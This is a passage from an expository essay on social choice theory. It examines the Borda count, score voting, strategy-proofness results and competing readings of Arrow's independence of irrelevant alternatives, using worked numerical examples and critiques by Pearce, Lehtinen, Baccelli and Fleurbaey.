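The number of candidates between x and y depends on the list of candidates as well as on how voters feel about x and y. In the kindergarten example, the Borda count gives x 9 points and y 6 in both profiles. We can add four slightly worse copies of y, in which the fifth child still gets her treatment but all the children get slightly fewer toys. The first four children rank x first, then y, then the copies, then z. In the severe profile, the fifth child ranks y first, then the copies, then x, then z.

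With seven alternatives, a first place is worth 6 points, so x gets 4 × 6 + 1 = 25 points and y wins with 4 × 5 + 6 = 26. Adding the copies has revealed that the fifth child's preference is strong. But y would also win in the mild profile, where x is worth 99 to her and y is worth 100, if she ranked the copies between them. She could do so because four barely different alternatives can fit into a very small gap. Anyone who wants y to win can exploit this by nominating poor imitations of y.

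Maskin keeps the set of candidates fixed and treats a candidate who doesn't run as one whom every voter ranks last. The second profile of 100 voters above is then an election without z, which y wins. If z runs and the 45 supporters of x rank z second, we get the first profile, and x wins. Every voter prefers x to z, so z has no chance of winning, but z's candidacy changes the winner.

Maskin would not call z a spoiler, because he defines a spoiler as a candidate who takes first places from another, and nobody ranks z first. He treats z's position as legitimate information about the 45 voters. That is reasonable if z entered the race for unrelated reasons. But if the supporters of x recruited z, the number of candidates in between partly reflects their campaign strategy. Modified independence removes the effect of candidates at the top or bottom of a ballot but leaves the effect of those in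 the middle, where an ally of x can help x most.

### Does score voting escape Arrow's theorem?

In *score voting*, also called range voting, each voter gives every candidate a number on a common scale, such as 0 to 10, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Hillinger (2004), in *On the Possibility of Democracy and Rational Collective Choice*, argues that all voting methods add up scores and are therefore cardinal, so Arrow's theorem, which concerns rankings, does not apply to them. On this view, the familiar paradoxes arise because most methods restrict which scores a voter may give. Hillinger proposes letting voters give each candidate 1, 0 or −1. With five candidates, this allows 240 different ballots, excluding those that give everyone the same score, compared with 5 under plurality voting.

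The claim is wrong for the Borda count and plurality voting, because Arrow's theorem covers any method that turns rankings into a social ranking, even if it adds up points to do so. The Borda count starts from rankings and violates pairwise independence in the two profiles of 100 voters.

The claim is correct for score voting if we take scores rather than rankings as the input. Total scores then satisfy Arrow's conditions for the same reasons that total utilities with a common unit do.

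But voters have to decide which scores to give. Suppose five voters use the full range, giving their favourite 10 and their least favourite 0. If C withdraws, each voter gives 10 to whichever remaining candidate they prefer and 0 to the other.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three voters, with C | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Two voters, with C | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Total, with C | 30 | 44 | 10 |
| Three voters, without C | 10 | 0 | |
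| Two voters, without C | 0 | 10 | |
| Total, without C | 30 | 20 | |

B wins by 44 to 30 while C is standing, and A wins by 30 to 20 after C withdraws. Nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. The three voters gave B a score of 8 because B was so much better than C, and without C they have no reason to. When voters scale their scores to the candidates standing, score voting amounts to relative utilitarianism and violates independence for the same reason.

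Sen's theorem implies that filling in the ballot differently would not help, as long as voters base their scores only on their preferences among the candidates. Suppose they all use the same fixed method to turn their cardinal preferences into scores. Multiplying a voter's utilities by 100 doesn't change her preferences, so it doesn't change her ballot or the result. The procedure for turning utilities into a social ranking is therefore invariant to rescaling each voter's utilities separately. With at least three candidates and no restrictions on preferences, it must violate independence for utilities or weak Pareto, since a method that treats everyone alike can't have a dictator.

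Weak Pareto can fail on a coarse scale. On Hillinger's three-point scale, anyone with a strict ranking of four candidates must give two of them the same score. If all voters prefer A to B but give both a 1, the two tie. Approval voting, which has only two scores, avoids both problems when voters' preferences divide the candidates into just two classes, but not when their preferences are finer.

Score voting therefore satisfies independence only if the meaning of a score doesn't depend on who else is standing. Voters might use 10 for the best government they think the country could have and 0 for the worst. B is then still an 8 after C withdraws, and still beats A by 44 to 30. As with the setting-contingent rule, someone has to decide what the end points are. Each score could instead stand for an absolute amount of benefit, which would need no end points.

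For the totals to measure how much is at stake, the scores must also be comparable between people. After C withdraws, the three supporters of A each gain 2 points if A wins, and the two supporters of B each gain 10 if B wins. B's victory is justified if a point is worth about the same to all five, but printing the same numbers on every ballot doesn't ensure this. Score voting escapes Arrow's theorem in the same way as utilitarianism does, by using comparisons between people. If the scores don't reflect such comparisons, we can still add them up to choose a winner, but we can only say that the winner has the highest total score, not the greatest total support.

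### The incentive to exaggerate

Even if scores have a clear meaning, voters may have reasons to give a score other than their true one. In the election with all three candidates, B beats A by 44 to 30. If two of A's three supporters lower B's score from 8 to 0, B's total falls to 28 and A wins. B's supporters can't exaggerate in response, because they have already given B a 10 and A a 0.

The Borda count has the same weakness. If the 100 voters in the second profile are ranking honestly, y wins by 155 to 145. But if 11 of the 45 supporters of x pretend to prefer z to y, y's total falls to 144 and x wins. If all 45 do so, the ballots match those of the first profile. To get their way, voters with a weak preference would therefore submit the same ballots that Maskin reads as evidence of a strong one.

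Maskin argues that the problem is worse for scores, because voters have an incentive to distort them even when there are only two candidates. If three voters honestly give A a 6 and B a 5, and two give B a 10 and A a 0, B wins by 35 to 18. The three can make A win by giving A a 10 and B a 0. With two candidates, the Borda count is majority voting, so nobody can gain by misreporting her ranking. Maskin adds that we can test someone's claim to prefer x to y by offering her the choice, whereas he knows of no such test for the strength of a preference, apart from looking at her attitudes to risk.

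A rule is *strategy-proof* if no voter can do better by misreporting her preferences, whatever the others do. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that a strategy-proof rule has a dictator if it always selects a single winner and at least three candidates can win. A rule that uses a lottery can be strategy-proof without having a dictator. For example, we could draw two candidates at random, then draw a voter at random and elect whichever of the two she prefers. She has no reason to lie, and each candidate's chance of winning is proportional to their Borda score. In the first profile of 100 voters, these chances are about 48 per cent for x, 37 per cent for y and 15 per cent for z. But every voter prefers x to z, so this rule gives a 15 per cent chance to a candidate whom the Pareto principle would exclude.

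Gibbard proved in 1977 that this problem is general for rules based on strict rankings. Every strategy-proof rule of this kind is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either responds to only one voter or has at most two possible winners. If there are at least three candidates and a strategy-proof rule never elects someone when all voters prefer a particular other candidate, the rule must be a *random dictatorship*, which draws a voter with fixed probabilities and elects her favourite.

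Aanund Hylland proved in 1980 that even when voters report vNM utilities, a strategy-proof rule for at least three candidates must still be a random dictatorship if it elects any candidate who is everyone's favourite. The chances in the lottery therefore can't depend on how strongly anyone feels. If we draw each kindergarten child with equal probability, x wins with a probability of 80 per cent in both the mild and the severe profile.

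A strategy-proof rule can use intensities if we drop the requirement that a unanimous favourite always wins. Suppose we draw a voter at random and offer her a choice between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. If she ranks A above B above C, she does best to take B when its utility is above the midpoint between the other two, and the toss when it is below, so her choice honestly reveals something about her intensities. The offer has to exclude A for certain, because she would take it whatever her intensities were. As a result, A wins with a probability of at most one half even if it is everyone's favourite.

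Gerasimou finds a similar difficulty in dividing goods. When people choose in random order, they have no reason to misreport their rankings. He extends this method to also use their lists of intensities. The extended method can produce a better allocation by his standard, but people can gain by misreporting their lists.

Strategy-proofness is demanding because it rules out even rare opportunities to gain by lying. In a large election, a voter is unlikely to change the result and may prefer to give her honest opinion. Neither theorem shows how many people will exaggerate. But voters who do exaggerate have more influence on the result than those who don't. If A's supporters use the whole scale strategically and B's supporters honestly report a mild preference, the totals reflect both the difference in tactics and any difference in how much the two groups care.

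## Is independence of irrelevant alternatives worth keeping?

The Borda count and relative utilitarianism can respond to intensities because they let a third alternative affect how society ranks x and y. Whether that is a fault depends on what independence is for, and economists have used the name for three different requirements:

- *Independence of what is off the menu*: society ranks the feasible alternatives without regard to anyone's preferences over infeasible ones.
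- *Menu independence*: adding or removing feasible alternatives doesn't change how society ranks the others.
- *Pairwise independence*: society ranks x and y by looking only at how people rank those two.

According to Peitler and Schlag, Amartya Sen pointed out in 1993 that Arrow had assumed menu independence without stating it. Sen also proved that dropping it doesn't remove the impossibility if we still require pairwise independence.

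### Two ways to count Borda points

In 1977 Sen distinguished two versions of the Borda count. The *broad* version awards points over all possible alternatives, and the *narrow* version only over the feasible ones. Suppose five people have to choose between x and y, and z is possible but not feasible.

| | Original preferences | After two people change their minds about z |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | y x z | y x z |
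| Two people | x z y | x y z |
| Points if z counts | x 7, y 6 | x 7, y 8 |
| Points if z doesn't count | x 2, y 3 | x 2, y 3 |

The broad version switches from x to y when two people change their preferences about z, an infeasible alternative. The narrow version chooses y in both cases, but under the original preferences, x moves ahead of y if z becomes feasible.

| Requirement | Broad Borda | Narrow Borda |
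|---|---|---|
| Independence of what is off the menu | Violates | Satisfies |
| Menu independence | Satisfies | Violates |
| Pairwise independence | Violates | Violates |

The distinction helps with Arrow's defence of independence, which used the case of a candidate who dies after people have voted. Arrow thought we should delete the name from every ballot and work out the winner from what remains. But a death changes the menu and leaves people's preferences as they were, whereas pairwise independence compares different sets of preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long dispute over whether Arrow confused two conditions. If we want a death not to reorder the survivors, the broad Borda count already ensures this, because they keep the points they had. Pearce objects to deleting the name at all, because we may still learn something about the survivors from how voters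 ranked the dead candidate.

Menu independence is also open to doubt. In an example of Sen's that Peitler and Schlag retell, a dinner guest would rather take nothing than take the last apple from the bowl, but would take the same apple if there were another. One could reply that taking the last apple and taking one of two are different alternatives. But if we describe alternatives that finely, no alternative appears on more than one menu, so menu independence no longer rules anything out.

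### What independence is supposed to protect

Independence reduces the information a society needs to make a choice. It lets a society choose between two feasible alternatives using only one comparison from each person. A broad Borda count over a hundred alternatives may need 197 comparisons from each person, who must also compare both feasible alternatives with the other 98.

In 1963 Arrow added that, ideally, we can observe people's preferences among available alternatives but not among unavailable ones. This is a reason to ignore unavailable alternatives, but not to ignore a third alternative that is available. The political scientist Gerry Mackie, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, gives the example of the American presidential election of 2000. Voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln were irrelevant to the contest between George W. Bush and Al Gore, but Ralph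 Nader was on the ballot, and voters' preferences about him were as observable as any others. Lehtinen (2011), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, argues that the appeal to observation fails in any case because people vote strategically, so even their ballots may not show what they prefer.

A more practical argument is that independence protects decisions from people who control the agenda. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, criticises the Borda count for being far too sensitive to minor variants of an alternative and to options that are worse for everyone than some other option. Whoever nominates alternatives can exploit this under the narrow version, and whoever lists the possible alternatives can exploit it under the broad version. If society's ranking of x and y depends only on people's preferences between them, whatever else is available,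 nobody can reverse that ranking by nominating z.

That protection is incomplete, because a chair who faces a Condorcet cycle can still obtain any result by choosing the order of the votes. We also don't need full independence to deal with copies. The Borda count scores an alternative by how many people prefer it to each of the others, and gives all comparisons equal weight. Nehring makes the rule more reliable by letting the weights depend on people's preferences. Maskin also thinks independence is stronger than we need to prevent spoilers.

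Iain McLean, another political scientist, defends independence as a safeguard against dishonest voting. Under the Borda count, voters can help their favorite by ranking a strong rival below candidates who have no chance. This doesn't work under a rule that compares each pair of candidates using only how voters rank those two. The benefit is real, but by Arrow's theorem we have to give up one of Arrow's other conditions to get it.

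### What the kindergarten refutes

Pearce switched from x to y when he learned how much more the fifth child had at stake. But, as he notes, the example satisfies independence trivially, because it has only two alternatives. It does refute the idea that a society needs to know only how people rank their options.

Jean Baccelli discusses in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* how Arrow's pairwise independence is equivalent to two conditions combined, if people may have any utilities. The first is independence for utilities. The second requires society to ignore any change to people's utilities that leaves each person's ranking the same, which prevents it from comparing different people's utilities. Someone who chooses y because the fifth child has more to lose rejects the second condition, but she can still accept the first, since she considers only what x and y would be like for the five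 children.

The example counts against independence itself only if a social choice rule may use nothing but preferences. Such a rule can't compare welfare directly, so it has to use further alternatives, like the ones Peitler and Schlag added, to reach y.

Pearce has a separate argument about independence itself, which assumes that only rankings are available. He imagines a sympathetic observer who is unsure what each alternative would be like for each person. The same ranking could reflect many different experiences, so she considers all of them and ranks the alternatives by how good she expects them to be. If she thinks that people's middle alternative is, on average, halfway between their best and worst, and that everyone has the same amount at stake, she will use the Borda count. For the five people above, she will prefer x if two of them put z between x and y, and y if those two put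 z last.

Pearce assumes that the observer has complete and transitive preferences, treats people symmetrically, and sides with them whenever they all agree. By Arrow's theorem, she must then violate pairwise independence. Pearce concludes that it would be irrational for her to satisfy it.

This is Arrow's theorem read backwards, so it won't persuade anyone who would rather give up one of the other conditions. It does show that a third alternative contributes evidence about what x and y would be like for everyone. If the observer already knew that exactly, she would have no need to consult z. She could therefore accept independence for utilities in every situation she thinks possible, and still violate pairwise independence when she has only rankings to go on. Similarly, Pearce doesn't object to the independence condition in John Nash's theory of bargaining, because bargainers' utilities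 already provide rich information about each pair of outcomes.

The biblical story of Solomon, which Piotr Dworczak suggested to Pearce, shows that the evidence need not be about intensity. Two women claim the same baby, and Solomon proposes cutting it in half.

| | Woman 1's ranking | Woman 2's ranking | Who gets the baby |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case | Woman 1, woman 2, cut | Woman 2, cut, woman 1 | Woman 1 |
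| Second case | Woman 1, cut, woman 2 | Woman 2, woman 1, cut | Woman 2 |

Each woman wants the baby for herself, whichever of them is the mother, so pairwise independence would require the same decision in both cases. Solomon decides differently because a mother would rather lose her child than see it killed.

### A case that doesn't depend on missing information

Fairness can give us a reason to violate independence even when we know everyone's welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by the economist Marc Fleurbaey. Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. We must decide whether to move one apple and one orange from Bob to Ann, which she will always favour and he will always oppose. An allocation is *envy-free* if neither of them would rather have the other's basket.

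Depending on Ann's and Bob's tastes, the present allocation may be envy-free and the new one not, or the reverse. Someone who cares about envy would reject the transfer in the first case and might accept it in the second. Yet Ann's preference between the two allocations is the same in both cases, and so is Bob's. The cases differ only in how each of them feels about having the other's basket.

In this example, the swapped baskets matter in themselves, not only as evidence about welfare. Ann's and Bob's utilities for the two allocations could be the same in both cases, so anyone who wants to avoid envy must reject independence for utilities as well as pairwise independence. Fleurbaey recommends a weaker condition, under which society may also consider which other options each person finds exactly as good as the two it is ranking. A strict welfarist can reply, as with inequality, that utilities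 should already reflect any envy that makes someone worse off. Fleurbaey's example is therefore a better objection to independence than the kindergarten example, but it will persuade only people who think fairness matters in its own right.

### Lehtinen's critique

In a later article of the same title, Lehtinen (2015) criticizes judging voting rules by the conditions they satisfy when everyone votes honestly. When people vote strategically, no rule satisfies independence.

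Suppose a committee votes between x and y, and the winner then faces z. One member has utilities of 100 for x, u for y and 0 for z. She thinks x would have a 30 per cent chance of beating z, and y an 80 per cent chance. Her expected utility is 30 if x wins the first vote and 0.8u if y does, so she votes for y when u is above 37.5. She prefers x to y either way, but her vote depends on how both compare with z. The committee counts only votes between x and y, and those votes already reflect the intensity of her preferences.

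Lehtinen considers this an advantage. On this view, the best candidate is the one with the highest total utility, and in Lehtinen's models strategic voting makes every common rule studied so far elect that candidate more often. Strategic votes tend to go to candidates with broad support, not to those with passionate supporters and many enemies.

Lehtinen also reconsiders one of Arrow's arguments for independence. Two people have utilities of 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C, and a third has 0.5, 1 and 0. B beats A by 2.8 to 2.5 when we add these up. If C drops out and we rescale everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 again, A wins by 2 to 1, which Arrow took as a reason to reject the rule. Lehtinen replies that the first two people still prefer A by only 0.1, so B remains the better choice even though their ballots can no longer show how weak that preference is.

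This reply relies on independence for utilities rather than refuting it, because B's lead in total utility depends only on what people think of A and B. Lehtinen rejects pairwise independence as a test of voting rules, along with the ban on comparing different people's utilities.

Two steps in the critique are weaker than they look. First, strategic voting may be able to violate every condition under every rule, but it needn't do so equally often. Lehtinen says only that nothing guarantees a difference, so whether there is one is an empirical question. Second, Lehtinen defends assuming comparable utilities in studies that compare voting rules on the ground that every rule faces the same utilities. But the choice of utilities can still favor some rules over others. If we multiply a passionate minority's utilities by ten, rules that sometimes choose what a minority prefers will score better.

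### Does giving up independence avoid comparing people?

Many social choice theorists think Arrow's theorem leaves a choice between comparing people's welfare and giving up independence. The Borda count and relative utilitarianism seem to give up independence without comparing people's welfare. Baccelli argues that giving up independence is itself a way of comparing their welfare.

We can say that a change is worth 60 per cent of one person's utility range from worst alternative to best, and 50 per cent of another's, without assuming that their utilities are comparable. Relative utilitarianism uses this information, but independence for utilities would forbid using it. The Borda count instead compares how many alternatives people place between x and y, which Baccelli regards as a comparison of personal data other than welfare.

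Both rules convert each person's preferences to a standard scale, then rank x and y using only the converted numbers for those two. A rule of this kind that satisfies weak Pareto must compare the converted numbers between people to avoid having a dictator. Without such comparisons, it could use only whether each person's number for x is higher or lower than her number for y, which is just her ranking of the two. The rule would then satisfy pairwise independence again and therefore have a dictator.

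Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond doubt that this is very profound, since even choosing a dictator requires comparing something. Clifford Hildreth similarly observed in 1953 that majority voting compares the number of people who gain with the number who lose. Lehtinen disagrees, because no ballot lets a voter choose between being one person under x and another person under y. I think Baccelli is right about what the rules do, since the Borda count treats a step in one voter's ranking as equal to a step in another's, but Lehtinen is right that nothing on the ballots shows the steps are equal. Anyone who gives up independence because comparisons seem unscientific will still have to decide how much of one person's preference outweighs another's.

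Baccelli also points out that a rule can keep independence for utilities and measure each person's utility in a separate unit if utilities have a meaningful zero. Suppose everyone's welfare is positive, and society ranks alternatives by multiplying people's welfare. If x gives two people 2 and 3, and y gives them 1 and 5, x wins by 6 to 5. Doubling the second person's numbers makes the products 12 and 10, so x still wins. The rule satisfies weak Pareto and has no dictator. It weighs proportional changes, so halving the first person's welfare outweighs raising the second's by two thirds. Lotteries can't provide the zero this rule requires.

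### One society and one set of preferences

Samuelson thought that welfare economics needs only one social ranking, for a society's actual profile, and so could ignore Arrow's theorem. The economist Ian Little argued similarly in 1952 that if tastes change, we have "a new world and a new order", and the new order need not resemble the old one in any particular way.

Arrow wanted a rule that a society could adopt before knowing its members' preferences. Serge Kolm later suggested that preferences people might have had are also relevant when we justify a procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows Sen in saying that the real disagreement is about whether the rankings at different profiles must be consistent with one another. That is a reasonable requirement for a voting rule that people will use many times. For a judgment about one existing society, Samuelson's reply seems correct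 to me. Arrow had said in 1950 that his theorem ruled out the functions Bergson and Samuelson used, but by 1983, as Pearce recounts, he described rumours that it did as "quite confused".

In 1976 Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved impossibility theorems for a single profile. In place of independence, they used *single-profile neutrality*, which requires that if everyone ranks x against y the same way they rank z against w, society must too. The theorems also assume that the profile contains enough different patterns of preference.

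Samuelson responded with an example about dividing 100 chocolates between two people. A version of it also shows how the impossibility arises. Each person wants more chocolates for themselves, and (50, 50) stands for an equal division. When they disagree, neutrality requires society always to side with person 1, always to side with person 2, or always to declare a tie.

If we can also throw chocolates away, society can't always declare a tie. If it did, it would be indifferent between (50, 50) and (30, 70), and between (30, 70) and (40, 40), and therefore between (50, 50) and (40, 40), although both people prefer (50, 50). One person must therefore always prevail, so society most prefers the division that gives that person everything.

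The fault lies with neutrality. Suppose we approve of taking 36 chocolates from someone who has all 100 and giving them to someone who has none. Neutrality then requires us to approve of taking 36 chocolates from someone who has only 36 and giving them to someone who already has 64. Samuelson wrote of a similar case that "one need not be a doctrinaire egalitarian to be speechless at this requirement". Pearce allows that neutrality may be more reasonable when the choice isn't about distribution, such as when a society chooses among public goods. Even there, as Aanund Hylland pointed out, a dictator at a single profile may just be someone who, like the conformist Zelig, is on the winning side of every issue.

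These theorems no longer apply if society may use preference intensities and compare them between people. Suppose each person's utility is a tenth of the square root of the number of chocolates she gets, so it ranges from 0 for none to 1 for all 100.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (64, 36) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| (36, 64) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| (0, 100) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

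Going from (100, 0) to (64, 36) raises total utility, and going from (36, 64) to (0, 100) lowers it. Ranking divisions by total utility satisfies strong Pareto and gives neither person control. It violates the neutrality of Parks, Kemp and Ng, but it satisfies a version that applies only when everyone's utilities for the two pairs are the same.

Preference intensities are not enough without comparisons between people. In one of these transfers, person 1's utility falls from 1 to 0.8 and person 2's rises from 0 to 0.6. In the other, person 1's falls from 0.6 to 0 and person 2's rises from 0.8 to 1. Multiplying person 1's utilities in the first transfer by 3 and subtracting 2.4 gives that person's utilities in the second. For person 2, dividing by 3 and adding 0.8 does the same. A neutrality condition that ignores each person's unit and zero therefore has to treat both transfers alike, and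 the impossibility returns. Sen's proof uses the same rescaling step, but applies it to one pair at different profiles instead of to different pairs at one profile.

To avoid it, we have to fix the two people's scales relative to each other, either by comparing their welfare or by giving them equal ranges, as in the table. At a single profile, no independence condition rules out using other alternatives to set those ranges. Applying the same method at other profiles, however, violates pairwise independence. Samuelson defended that condition in 1967, but in a 1987 passage that Pearce quotes, he accepted that he and Bergson were violating it. He considered this reasonable because most ethical systems judge who is deserving by how people react to "a vast panoply of possible situations".
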